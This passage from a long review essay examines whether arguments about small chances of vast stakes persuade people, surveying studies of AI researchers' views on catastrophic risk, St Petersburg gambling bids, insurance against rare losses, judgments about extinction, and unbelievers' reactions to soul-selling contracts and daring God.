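A theist may rate the cosmological argument highly because they already believe in God, or they may believe in God because the argument convinced them. A religious upbringing may also have produced both the belief and the respect for the argument. De Cruz acknowledges in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* that neither Tobia's findings nor similar ones De Cruz published with Johan De Smedt in 2016 establish which explanation is correct.

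De Cruz therefore asked philosophers of religion to describe in their own words how their beliefs had changed and how those beliefs related to their work. De Cruz concluded from their answers that upbringing and personal experience shape philosophers' views, and quotes Ghazali, who used wager-like reasoning before Pascal, on noticing as a boy that Christian youths always grew up to be Christians. Self-reports can also mislead, because people may not notice what influenced them, and philosophers may not like to admit that anything but argument did.

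Such influences are not always a sign of irrationality. In the 2020 PhilPapers poll, 70% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Jackson's defence of the wager also starts from permissivism, though many of these philosophers presumably think the evidence about God is too one-sided for the defence to apply.

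### AI researchers before and after a warning

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts for their opinions before and after giving them something to read. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Of the 111 participants, two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. About ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

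The participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the AI model Claude to extract common objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then based the statements on the leading ones. Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

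Each participant then read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the fear that AI will not reliably do what people want
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with a vivid scenario set in the near future
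- a WIRED news story about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

Afterwards, people were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers of the news story answered much like everyone else. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four, but it didn't change their opinions much.

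Field's survey was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Their answers varied so widely that comparing the average answers after two passages would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a small shift. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, which gave people little time to reconsider their field.

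None of the four passages, as Field describes them, is a wager-style argument. The three warnings describe terrible outcomes, but they offer reasons to find those outcomes more believable rather than reasons to act despite doubting them. All nine statements also omit the size of the stakes, and Field doesn't report how probable the participants thought a catastrophe was. The result is therefore evidence about whether short warnings change experts' opinions, but it is almost no evidence about whether vast stakes would persuade them.

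The answers that people gave before reading are more suggestive:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
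| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

If 43% think the risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must think both, assuming the same people answered both questions. Academics and safety researchers were much further apart on whether the risks are overstated (1.70 points) than on whether researchers should be concerned (0.76 points). We would expect this pattern if some doubters think a catastrophe is unlikely but would be too serious to ignore.

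It is also what we would expect from people who think 50% is an exaggeration and 5% is about right, and who need no wager to justify concern at 5%. Such people are not rare, since roughly 40% of respondents in a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, thought there was more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Other participants in Field's survey may have had lesser catastrophes in mind. One wrote that the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, not evil AI destroying humanity. Being "concerned" also doesn't commit anyone to doing anything.

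### Whether the doubters had heard the arguments

Field thinks many doubters are unfamiliar with AI safety research. Participants rated their knowledge of several technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and pursue certain other subgoals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew less about it were more likely to say that the risks are overstated and that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

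The figures don't support Field's description of the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong. Knowing about instrumental convergence has a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Its correlation with agreeing that researchers should be concerned is only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

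As with the philosophers, the direction of influence is uncertain. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, and a few safety researchers who did both could produce much of the correlation. If ignorance were the main obstacle, one might also have expected Russell's excerpt to have a larger effect. Field reports changes in opinion by passage, not by how worried or well-informed readers were beforehand, so the survey can't show whether the passages worked better on people already inclined to agree.

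The comments Field selected from participants suggest why the passages did not persuade them. One complained that a passage offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line. These are reasons to think the catastrophe less likely, and nobody quoted objected to being asked to act on a tiny probability. The comment closest to Pascal's reasoning came from a participant who, when asked about the top misconception regarding catastrophic risk from AI, said the biggest danger was that people would rule out such a catastrophe as impossible.

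## Experiments on small chances of very large outcomes

Field did not vary how much was at stake while holding the chance of catastrophe fixed. Gambling researchers can do this because they announce the odds and the prize.

### What people pay to play the St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if it happens on the second and $4 if it happens on the third, and the prize keeps doubling. The expected value, in dollars, is

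(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

which grows without limit. Someone who followed expected value would give everything they owned to play once, although half of all games pay only $1.

*Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) traces the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1713 letter, in which the game used a die. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained people's reluctance to pay by arguing that extra money matters less the more you have, and suggested that any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for 20 ducats. Nicolaus preferred the idea that a long run of tails is "morally impossible", meaning too unlikely for anyone to bother about.

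People usually offer far less than $20 to play the St. Petersburg game. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 one week in advance, so that it would feel like their own money, and then had them bid for one real game. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people said what they would pay for a hypothetical game, and their median was $1.50. About 6% of them would pay nothing, and a quarter offered more than $2. The highest bid was $50,000, possibly because the game's infinite expected value persuaded that bidder.

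Hayden and Platt also asked people to bid on games that stop after a fixed number of tosses. Allowing 15 tosses instead of 3 raises the top prize from $8 to $32,768 and the expected value from $2.50 to $8.50. The typical bid was $1.50 or $2 in every version. This is close to a direct test of a wager-style argument, and hardly anyone responded to the larger stakes.

Confusion doesn't explain the low bids very well, since all 20 students in the real game correctly stated the chances of winning each prize up to $64. Distrust, the obvious reason for refusing Pascal's mugger, doesn't explain them well either. Only 8 of the 254 comments people left about their bids mentioned a suspected trick or the limits of what anyone could pay. The largest group, 105, discussed the chances of particular outcomes, such as one from a person who bid $8 and noted a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even.

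Hayden and Platt conclude that people value the game by its median, the middle result when all possible games are ranked by payout. Half of games pay $1 and half pay $2 or more, so the median is conventionally $1.50, however large the jackpot. They also argue that the full game has no true expected value, because its average payout never settles however often you play, and so no bid is a mistake. That argument doesn't apply to the low bids for the 15-toss game, which has an expected value of $8.50.

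Their participants offered more per game when they could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times. This fits Monton's point about gambles you can repeat.

### Whether people have a cut-off

Neugebauer tested Nicolaus Bernoulli's idea by asking people to bid on games of different lengths. Bids stopped rising once the extra prizes had a chance of 1 in 64 or less, and in two further studies they stopped at around 1 in 16. He concludes that people neglect outcomes less likely than that. If they did so in every decision, they would ignore Brennan's 1% chance of human extinction from AI, however high the stakes.

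But a person with no cut-off who bids the median would also stop raising their bid as the game gets longer. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) provide a way to check in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*. They offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine short games to play with their own money. The prize was €2 if heads came up on the first toss and doubled with each extra toss it took to get heads. A player who never got heads won nothing. Each game cost 25 cents less than its expected value, so someone following expected value would accept them all. The experimenters then picked one of each person's nine decisions at random and carried it out.

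| Maximum tosses | Fee | Top prize | Chance of finishing ahead | Share who paid to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 38% | 80% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 22% | 53% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 24% | 27% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 12% | 17% |

Someone who ignored every prize with a chance of 1 in 64 or less would value all the games with five or more tosses at €5, so they would pay €4.75 for five tosses but refuse to pay €5.75 for six. Acceptance fell from 53% to 43% between those two games, in the middle of a fairly steady decline, whereas it would have collapsed if everyone had this cut-off. People may have different cut-offs, or they may dislike risking more money for the same expected profit of 25 cents. Such ordinary caution also fits the fall in acceptance between five and seven tosses, over which the chance of finishing ahead slightly improves.

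Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts the opposite of neglect. It includes probability weighting, the idea that people choose as if small chances were larger than they are. Someone who treats a 1% chance as though it were 5% will overpay for lottery tickets and insurance.

Applying this to the St Petersburg game makes the puzzle worse. Suppose that doubling a prize makes it 1.8 times as attractive, while halving its probability reduces its weight by only a third. Each further toss then adds 1.8 × 2/3 = 1.2 times as much appeal as the toss before it, and the total is infinite again. *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) shows that even a lottery with a finite expected value can seem infinitely attractive in a later version of the theory. Pascal's mugger could easily persuade a person who judged gambles this way. Bids of $1.50 suggest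 that few people judge St Petersburg games this way, though many buy lottery tickets.

### Insurance against rare losses

Insurance experiments are about avoiding a loss, which makes them more like warnings about AI than like Pascal's promise of heaven. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the probability of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. There, the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents.

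Few people care about an expected loss of 4 cents, so the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%. The expected loss was now 40 cents a round, or $20 over 50 rounds. Participants split in a similar way, and the split lasted through all 50 rounds. People may have learned little from experience, because someone facing a 1% risk 50 times has about a 60% chance of never suffering the loss. Still, raising the stakes tenfold did not persuade everyone to buy insurance.

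*The Will to Believe* seems to predict something like this. If people first decide whether a possibility is real to them, and only then consider how bad it would be, some will pay nothing and others a lot, and raising the stakes will affect only the second group. But William James thought that upbringing and loyalty make a hypothesis live or dead, and these don't explain why someone would dismiss a 1% chance of losing $40. The people who bid nothing had been told the odds, and may have accepted them and decided to take the risk. To find out, researchers would have to ask people, before they bid, how real the danger felt.

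*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found that participants in laboratory studies bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One proposed explanation is that people don't protect themselves against a loss if its probability is below some threshold. The other is that each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing $1,000 is less than ten times as bad as losing $100. Either would make an argument based on vast stakes less persuasive. Under the second, people could take full account of the tiny probability and still find the catastrophe less frightening than its size implies.

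Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may not think it worth the time and effort to find out how likely a rare event is. This could explain why a homeowner never looks up the local flood risk, and it is a more charitable explanation than Pascal's of why an heir doesn't examine his title-deeds. It can't explain why people bid nothing in laboratory experiments where the experimenter tells them the probability.

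Outside the laboratory, the odds are usually vague. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss, in which some participants learned the exact probability and others were given an ambiguous one. Many people in both groups would pay nothing for protection. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest were willing to pay more. Stating exact odds may make a danger easier to dismiss. If so, most laboratory studies underestimate how strongly people respond to warnings that don't include a number. However, the participants had no reason to doubt that the loss could happen. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary may not become more worried on hearing that its probability is unknown.

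### How much worse extinction seems than a near miss

Bostrom's largest numbers depend on Parfit's view that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of nearly everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked whether other people share this view. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap in badness was greater. Someone who chooses the gap between 80% and 100% sees extinction as uniquely bad.

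Some participants saw one of four changed versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone. The fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived.

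| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the shares of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The two public samples contained 1,251 and 855 people, but the last column is based on only 71. Schubert and colleagues think that people answering the plain question focus on the deaths, and the smaller catastrophe causes nearly as many. The zebra result supports this, since people presumably grieve less for zebras.

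A few sentences about the future therefore changed many people's view of what is at stake, including people who would probably not have reached Parfit's view unprompted. Some may have taken those sentences as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Participants also did not have to judge how likely extinction was or give anything up to prevent it. A person can agree that extinction would be uniquely bad and still think that spending money to prevent it is a waste.

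The specialists' answers don't show whether their views led them into the field or came from working in it. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may lead people to work on preventing it. But someone could just as easily join the field because they think the risk is 20%, and then pick up Parfit's view from colleagues.

### How likely extinction has to be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction is within a century, and how likely it would have to be to become society's very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143, the medians were 15% and 40%.

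Most of these people don't count as doubters for the purposes of a wager-style argument, because 5% is not a tiny probability. They also didn't hold their priorities very firmly. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Yet 71% of the same sample said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority, so at least a third must have given conflicting answers. A separate group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

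The researchers then tried to make the stakes more vivid by first asking half of 1,000 participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median required likelihood for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Participants did respond to scale, but the response was small given that humanity is about 8,200 times as large as the city. If they counted every life equally, even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should put extinction first at a probability of about 0.012%.

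The change in the required likelihood did not come with a clear change in people's priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor issues such as healthcare and education) to +3 (strongly favor reducing extinction risk), those who had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues directly taught expected value to half of 568 people. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and included an example about an unlikely volcanic eruption that was worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Most people learned the method, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use it when answering questions about extinction. Their average priority rating was −0.69, compared with −0.68 for people without the training.

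The training's one effect was to lower estimates of the chance of extinction, which would not help anyone hoping to raise concern. The median estimate was 12% in the untrained group and 5% in the trained one. Practice with unlikely disasters may have brought smaller numbers to mind, but it is hard to be sure because the comparison group had no lesson. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) designed a better comparison for a study of donations, *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*. They invented a nonsensical "midontic" decision theory that made the same recommendations as expected value. Comparing lessons in the two theories separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of being told what to choose.

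A person can understand expected value and still rank healthcare first without making a mistake, because the ranking depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about this in any detail. About a quarter of their American participants put the chance of extinction below 1%. These participants are the best candidates for a wager-style argument, but the average ratings combine their answers with those of people who thought extinction quite likely.

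### When the numbers get very large

A wager-style argument works only if people care much more about a billion lives than about a million. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 adults in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. On average, the participants allotted £13,175 to save one person in Britain, about £14,900 to save five, and about £76,000 to save 10,812, or £7.04 per person.

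The £100,000 limit prevented participants from spending in proportion on the largest group. It doesn't explain why spending differed so little between one life and five, because only two or three participants reached the limit for either. Overall, each tenfold increase in the number of lives added about £14,000 to spending. If that pattern continued, replacing the 8.2 billion people alive today with Bostrom's ten quadrillion future people would add about £84,000, whereas his argument requires concern to grow more than a millionfold. Nobody has tested numbers nearly that large, and 25 people are too few to establish how spending rises even with small numbers of lives.

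The same people also lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about real people in danger. Their brains responded less when more British people were at risk, but more when they themselves could lose more lottery credits. But brain activity is a poor guide to what someone would do, and the spending figures did at least rise with the number of lives.

Higher stakes can also make people more cautious. In *Is human life worth peanuts?*, participants chose between a safe and a risky plan for saving lives, and were less willing to gamble with 600 lives than with six. Pascal's wager differs in that only the gamble's prize grows while the safe option stays the same, but the result is a reason not to assume that higher stakes always make people bolder.

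### A sure good against a long shot

Researchers do not seem to have tested how ordinary people respond to Pascal's mugging, or to a choice between a modest good that is certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast one. Claims about how most people would respond rest largely on philosophers' guesses.

Existing experiments use much better odds or much smaller prizes. In 2014, *Distribution of lifespan gain from primary prevention intervention* asked 396 members of the British public to choose between one guaranteed extra year of life and a gamble for ten. At the worst odds offered, 2%, the gamble was worth 0.2 years on average, so anyone who refused it chose the option with the higher expected value. Testing whether a large enough prize would change their minds would have required keeping the odds at 2% and offering, say, 500 years.

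Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes recruited 1,506 British adults, who earned 75 pence by filling in questionnaires and could give it to real charities. One type of charity reliably does some good, as a soup kitchen does. The other has a small and uncertain chance of preventing something terrible, such as a nuclear war. The researchers expected people who dislike risk to choose the reliable type, and optimists and people good with numbers to choose the other type. None of these traits predicted the choice, and neither did empathy.

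When participants saw only one charity, those who care about results more than the pleasure of giving were more likely to support a long shot. This is weak evidence that such donors are open to appeals of this kind. Unusually, the study let people judge the probabilities for themselves, as they would have to in a real wager. The drawback is that it is unclear whether a donor to the nuclear charity thought its chance of success was one in a billion or one in ten.

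Even people who like this kind of reasoning have reservations about it. In *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report on about 1,850 people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On average, respondents somewhat agreed that they were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact. They neither agreed nor disagreed, on average, with being roughly risk-neutral even if it made them more likely to have no impact at all, as following expected value would often require.

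A researcher running the missing experiment could only offer a vast prize hypothetically. Hayden and Platt found that people bid similar amounts in real and imaginary games, which is some evidence that hypothetical answers are honest. But those people were deciding whether to give up a couple of dollars, which is roughly what Pascal's mugger asks for and far less than Pascal himself asks for.

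## Laboratory studies of unbelievers facing religious stakes

In the gambling and insurance experiments, researchers announced the odds, and participants had no reason to doubt that the prize or the loss was possible. An atheist considering Pascal's wager does doubt that heaven is possible. But if people who say they have no soul, or that there is no God, still behave as if something were at risk, their credence in these things may be higher than they report. Even a very small credence can produce a large expected value when multiplied by a vast stake.

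### Selling a soul for two dollars

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, offered university students $2 to sign a piece of paper and then rip it up. According to the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, the student would "hereby sell my soul, after my death, to Scott Murphy", the experimenter. The page had a printed note at the bottom that this was not a legal or binding contract.

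About four in five students refused to sell their souls, and religious students were apparently no more reluctant than the others. Alogna, Bering and colleagues (2019) report in *Religious Intuitions and the Nature of "Belief"* that even people who denied having a soul were reluctant to sell it.

The experimenter argued against each student's decision. Some students conceded that they had no rational reason for refusing and said they just didn't want to sign. Students made such admissions more often about the soul contract than about a standard moral dilemma, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers called this reaction moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a judgment while being puzzled that you can't support it.

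According to McHugh's (2018) doctoral thesis, *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*, the study behind these findings had a final sample of only 30, never went through peer review, and had not been directly replicated. Even if half of the 30 denied having a soul, comparing them with the other 15 would miss all but a very large effect of religious belief.

Later work has mostly been about two other stories from the same study, one about consensual sex between adult siblings and one about eating flesh from a donated corpse. The original researchers wrote both stories so that nobody came to harm. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) checked whether readers of the sibling story believed that. They found 14 people who had no supporting reason to disapprove. Three of them disapproved anyway, and only one did so in the stubborn and puzzled way that the definition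 of dumbfounding requires. One objection, raised in the lecture slides, is that Royzman and colleagues left out the comparison with the stolen drug. McHugh reliably produced dumbfounding in three studies, but these used moral stories and not the soul contract, so the task most relevant to Pascal has the least support.

Royzman's doubt about the sibling story also applies to the contract. The note at the bottom could reassure students that no court would award Murphy their souls, but few can have worried about that. If souls exist and signatures can transfer them, the transfer may not depend on contract law. A student who thought this barely possible had a reason to refuse that the note did not remove.

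Suppose a student thinks losing a soul would be as bad as losing L dollars, and gives a probability of p that signing would cause this. If nothing else matters to the student, refusing the $2 makes sense whenever

p × L > 2

Someone who considers the loss as bad as losing $10 million does better in expectation by refusing the $2 at any credence above one in 5 million. The same is true of nearly everyone who isn't quite certain that signing is harmless. But a student with a credence of zero would also refuse if signing felt creepy and $2 didn't make up for the feeling.

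Offering more money would help to tell these students apart. Those who only find the contract creepy should sign for $200 or $2,000, but those who think they might be risking eternity should hold out for far more.

Philosophers expect people to keep their wallets when Pascal's mugger threatens them, ignoring an improbable but enormous loss. Most of these students turned down $2, as if to avoid such a loss. The two reactions look inconsistent, but a habit of refusing bizarre proposals from strangers would explain both without any thought about the stakes.

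### Atheists who dared God

Marjaana Lindeman and colleagues measured arousal in atheists and religious people as they dared God aloud to do terrible things. Jarrett (2013), in *Atheists as stressed as believers when daring God to do bad things*, reports that they recruited 16 atheists through a skeptics' group and 13 religious people through a Bible group, all Finns aged 17 to 45. Each person read out 36 sentences while a machine measured skin conductance, which rises as the fingers sweat and so indicates arousal. Some sentences were dares, such as "I dare God to make someone murder my parents cruelly". Others were offensive but did not mention God, such as one saying it is okay to kick a puppy in the face, and the rest were neutral remarks about things like the weather.

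The atheists described the dares as less unpleasant than the believers did. But the atheists' skin conductance was higher during the dares than during the neutral sentences, and it rose about as much as the believers' did.

The thought of one's parents being murdered is upsetting whether or not God is involved, so Lindeman and colleagues tested 19 more atheists and added wishes to match the dares. For example, they paired "I dare God to make me die of cancer" with "I wish I would die of cancer". The dares still produced more arousal than the wishes. They concluded that atheists are ambivalent about God, with feelings that conflict with their stated beliefs.

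The second experiment is better because each atheist's reaction to a dare can be compared with their own reaction to a wish. But the dares and wishes differ in more than the mention of God. Rees (2013) suggests that asking someone to do something feels different from wishing for it, because a request could bring it about. Atheists are used to talking to people who can hear them, so the form of a dare may make them uneasy even though they know nobody is listening. Jarrett adds that they may have been thinking of religious friends and relatives, or may have disliked speaking as though God were real.

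Having atheists dare Zeus or Father Christmas to give them cancer would be a useful check. If those dares were just as stressful, Rees would probably be right. If people sweated only when daring God, that would suggest Christianity was still something of a live option for them, in James's sense, or at least that they had grown up around people who took it seriously.

The similarity between atheists and believers is weaker evidence. A simple comparison of groups of 16 and 13 would reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation or more. The believers also may not have been afraid. They were no more likely than the atheists to refuse to say the dares, or to take them back when given the chance. Someone who trusts in a loving God would be unlikely to expect God to murder their parents when asked, but might feel ashamed of asking. Skin conductance can't distinguish shame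 from fear, so the atheists and the believers may have been sweating for different reasons.

### A ghost, a curse and a wooden box

Ghost stories allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can randomly assign who hears one. In a 2005 study that Alogna and colleagues describe, people who were told that someone had recently seen a ghost in the laboratory cheated less on a competitive task when left alone there. The researchers didn't ask whether these people believed in an afterlife.

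In a follow-up presented as a conference poster, Alogna and colleagues told some participants that a university employee had recently died in the laboratory, and mentioned in passing that people had since seen the employee's ghost. While the participants did a mindfulness exercise, a remote-controlled light flickered for several seconds. Everyone's skin conductance rose, but it rose more among those who had heard the story, whether or not they believed that people survive death. Those who had heard the story also said they were more afraid.

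However, the comparison group heard nothing about a death. Being alone in a room where someone has just died is unpleasant even without a ghost, so the death alone might account for the extra fear. Telling a second group about the employee's death but not the ghost would have settled this.

Other demonstrations change what the unbeliever could lose. The anthropologist Scott Atran shows students a wooden box that he pretends is an African relic. He tells them that it will destroy whatever they put inside if they feel negatively about religion. Students who doubt that God exists happily put in a pencil. Most will put in a driver's license, though only after hesitating, and few will put in a hand.

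We would expect this if the students thought there was a tiny chance that the box's powers were real and multiplied that chance by what they might lose. They seem more sensitive to stakes than Hayden and Platt's participants, whose bids hardly rose as the top prize grew. But students might also fear that a strange box contains something like a mousetrap, or reasonably suspect the professor of playing a trick. Atran's demonstration would need a second box, with no story attached, before we could learn much about religion from it.

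In Smithyman's *Even skeptics believe in magic*, a psychology newsletter, British adults who denied believing in magic imagined meeting a witch on an empty street. She offered either a good spell for wealth and happiness or an evil curse on their future. Nobody accepted the curse. This is not very surprising, because accepting it brought no benefit, and even someone certain that magic isn't real would lose nothing by declining.

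### Following a superstition you reject

The psychologist Jane Risen has a general explanation for behavior like this. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and assume that deliberate thinking corrects any intuitive mistake it detects. Risen and Nussbaum (2015), in *Believing What You Don't Believe*, argue that people often notice a mistake without correcting it. A person can recognize that a superstition is impossible and still go along with it. Risen (2016), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, calls this acquiescence.

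The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, gives the example of students who avoid stepping on a seal in the floor of a campus building, although they know it won't affect whether they graduate. Walking around the seal takes a second or two, and failing to graduate would be a disaster.

In earlier experiments, Risen and Thomas Gilovich studied the feeling that tempting fate is bad luck. In one, people read about a man who had applied to Stanford and received a Stanford T-shirt from his mother. They thought he was less likely to get in if he wore the shirt while waiting to hear than if he put it in a drawer. Risen and Gilovich concluded that tempting fate makes people imagine the bad outcome, and that an outcome that comes to mind easily seems more likely.

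A vivid account of hell could work in the same way, making hell seem more probable just by making it easy to picture. Some of the wager's appeal would then come from a mistake about probability, which Pascal's argument isn't supposed to depend on. People who acquiesce in a superstition, by contrast, keep their considered opinion but act against it because correcting themselves doesn't seem worth the trouble.

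### Whether unease gives a wager anything to work on

None of these researchers offered participants heaven or gave them an argument based on the stakes. Whether such an argument would persuade the same people depends on why they behave as they do.

The unbelievers in these studies may still give the religious claim some credence. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether they have a soul might put the chance at 5%, and none of the studies seems to have asked for a number. The "no" itself may also be unstable. Alogna and colleagues describe an older experiment that asked people whether they prayed "frequently" or "on occasion". People tended to say no to the first and yes to the second, however often they really prayed, and then rated themselves as less religious after a no and more religious after a yes. Some of the unbelievers may therefore have been less settled than a questionnaire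 suggests, in which case Pascal's table applies to them as he intended.

Upbringing is another possible explanation. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a study in which Stephanie Anglin used the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how people sort pairs of words. She found that automatic associations about the soul and the afterlife were equally strong in religious and nonreligious people, perhaps because both groups had formed them as children. William James blamed upbringing for making foreign religions seem dead to people, and it may also keep a familiar religion partly alive for people who have left it. A Leiden University student thesis, *Investigating the N400-Component as an Implicit Measure of Supernatural Belief*, looked for such beliefs more directly, in electrical recordings of the brain, and found nothing statistically significant.

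An association learned in childhood need not involve any credence. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word *alief* for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. A visitor on the glass Skywalk at the Grand Canyon may tremble and grip the handrail while trusting the engineers completely. Similarly, people can shrink from selling a soul because they associate souls with something precious, or fear a ghost because they associate ghosts with fear. The Skywalk visitor would probably not pay $500 for a parachute, and there is little reason to expect her to respond to a wager either.

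People can also answer questions about the dead incorrectly when they have nothing to gain or lose. Alogna and colleagues cite a study by Jesse Bering in which some participants were confident that consciousness ends at death, yet reasoned that a dead man would know he was dead. Bering thinks this happens because nobody can imagine having no mind. Such mistakes show that people's intuitions don't always match their opinions, and hidden hopes or fears about the afterlife aren't needed to explain them.

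Alogna and colleagues don't choose among these explanations, and they raise the possibility that behavior changes belief. Someone who notices that they won't sign the contract may infer that they believe in souls more than they thought. Pascal similarly expected belief to follow from taking holy water and attending masses. An evangelist could argue that a student who won't sell their soul for $2 can't be sure they don't have one, but the student could truthfully answer that signing felt unpleasant and $2 wasn't enough.

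I think that answer fits most of these results best. It requires no hidden belief, and it explains why the behavior appears when giving in to the feeling requires almost no sacrifice. The students gave up $2, and the people avoiding the seal walked a few extra steps. The atheists who dared God said the words even though their fingers sweated. Pascal asks for years of prayer and attendance at mass, and someone who merely finds it unpleasant to tempt God can more easily stay away from church than go.

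## Studies that expose people to arguments for AI catastrophe

Researchers studying opinions about AI catastrophe, unlike those who tested unbelievers, have given people arguments to consider. Some participants read for a few minutes, and others debated for months. Most answered the same kinds of questions before and after.

### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked about 570 members of the American public how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Grace calls the exercise "small and scrappy" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

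They ran four versions. In the first, people saw counterarguments below each argument. For example, the "second species" argument holds that humans dominate other animals because we are cleverer, so a cleverer AI will dominate us. One reply in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles.

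Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates said the argument was fairly compelling. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth versions, and estimates then rose overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between increases and decreases about 7% of the time. The average rise was very small, at about 1.3 percentage points.

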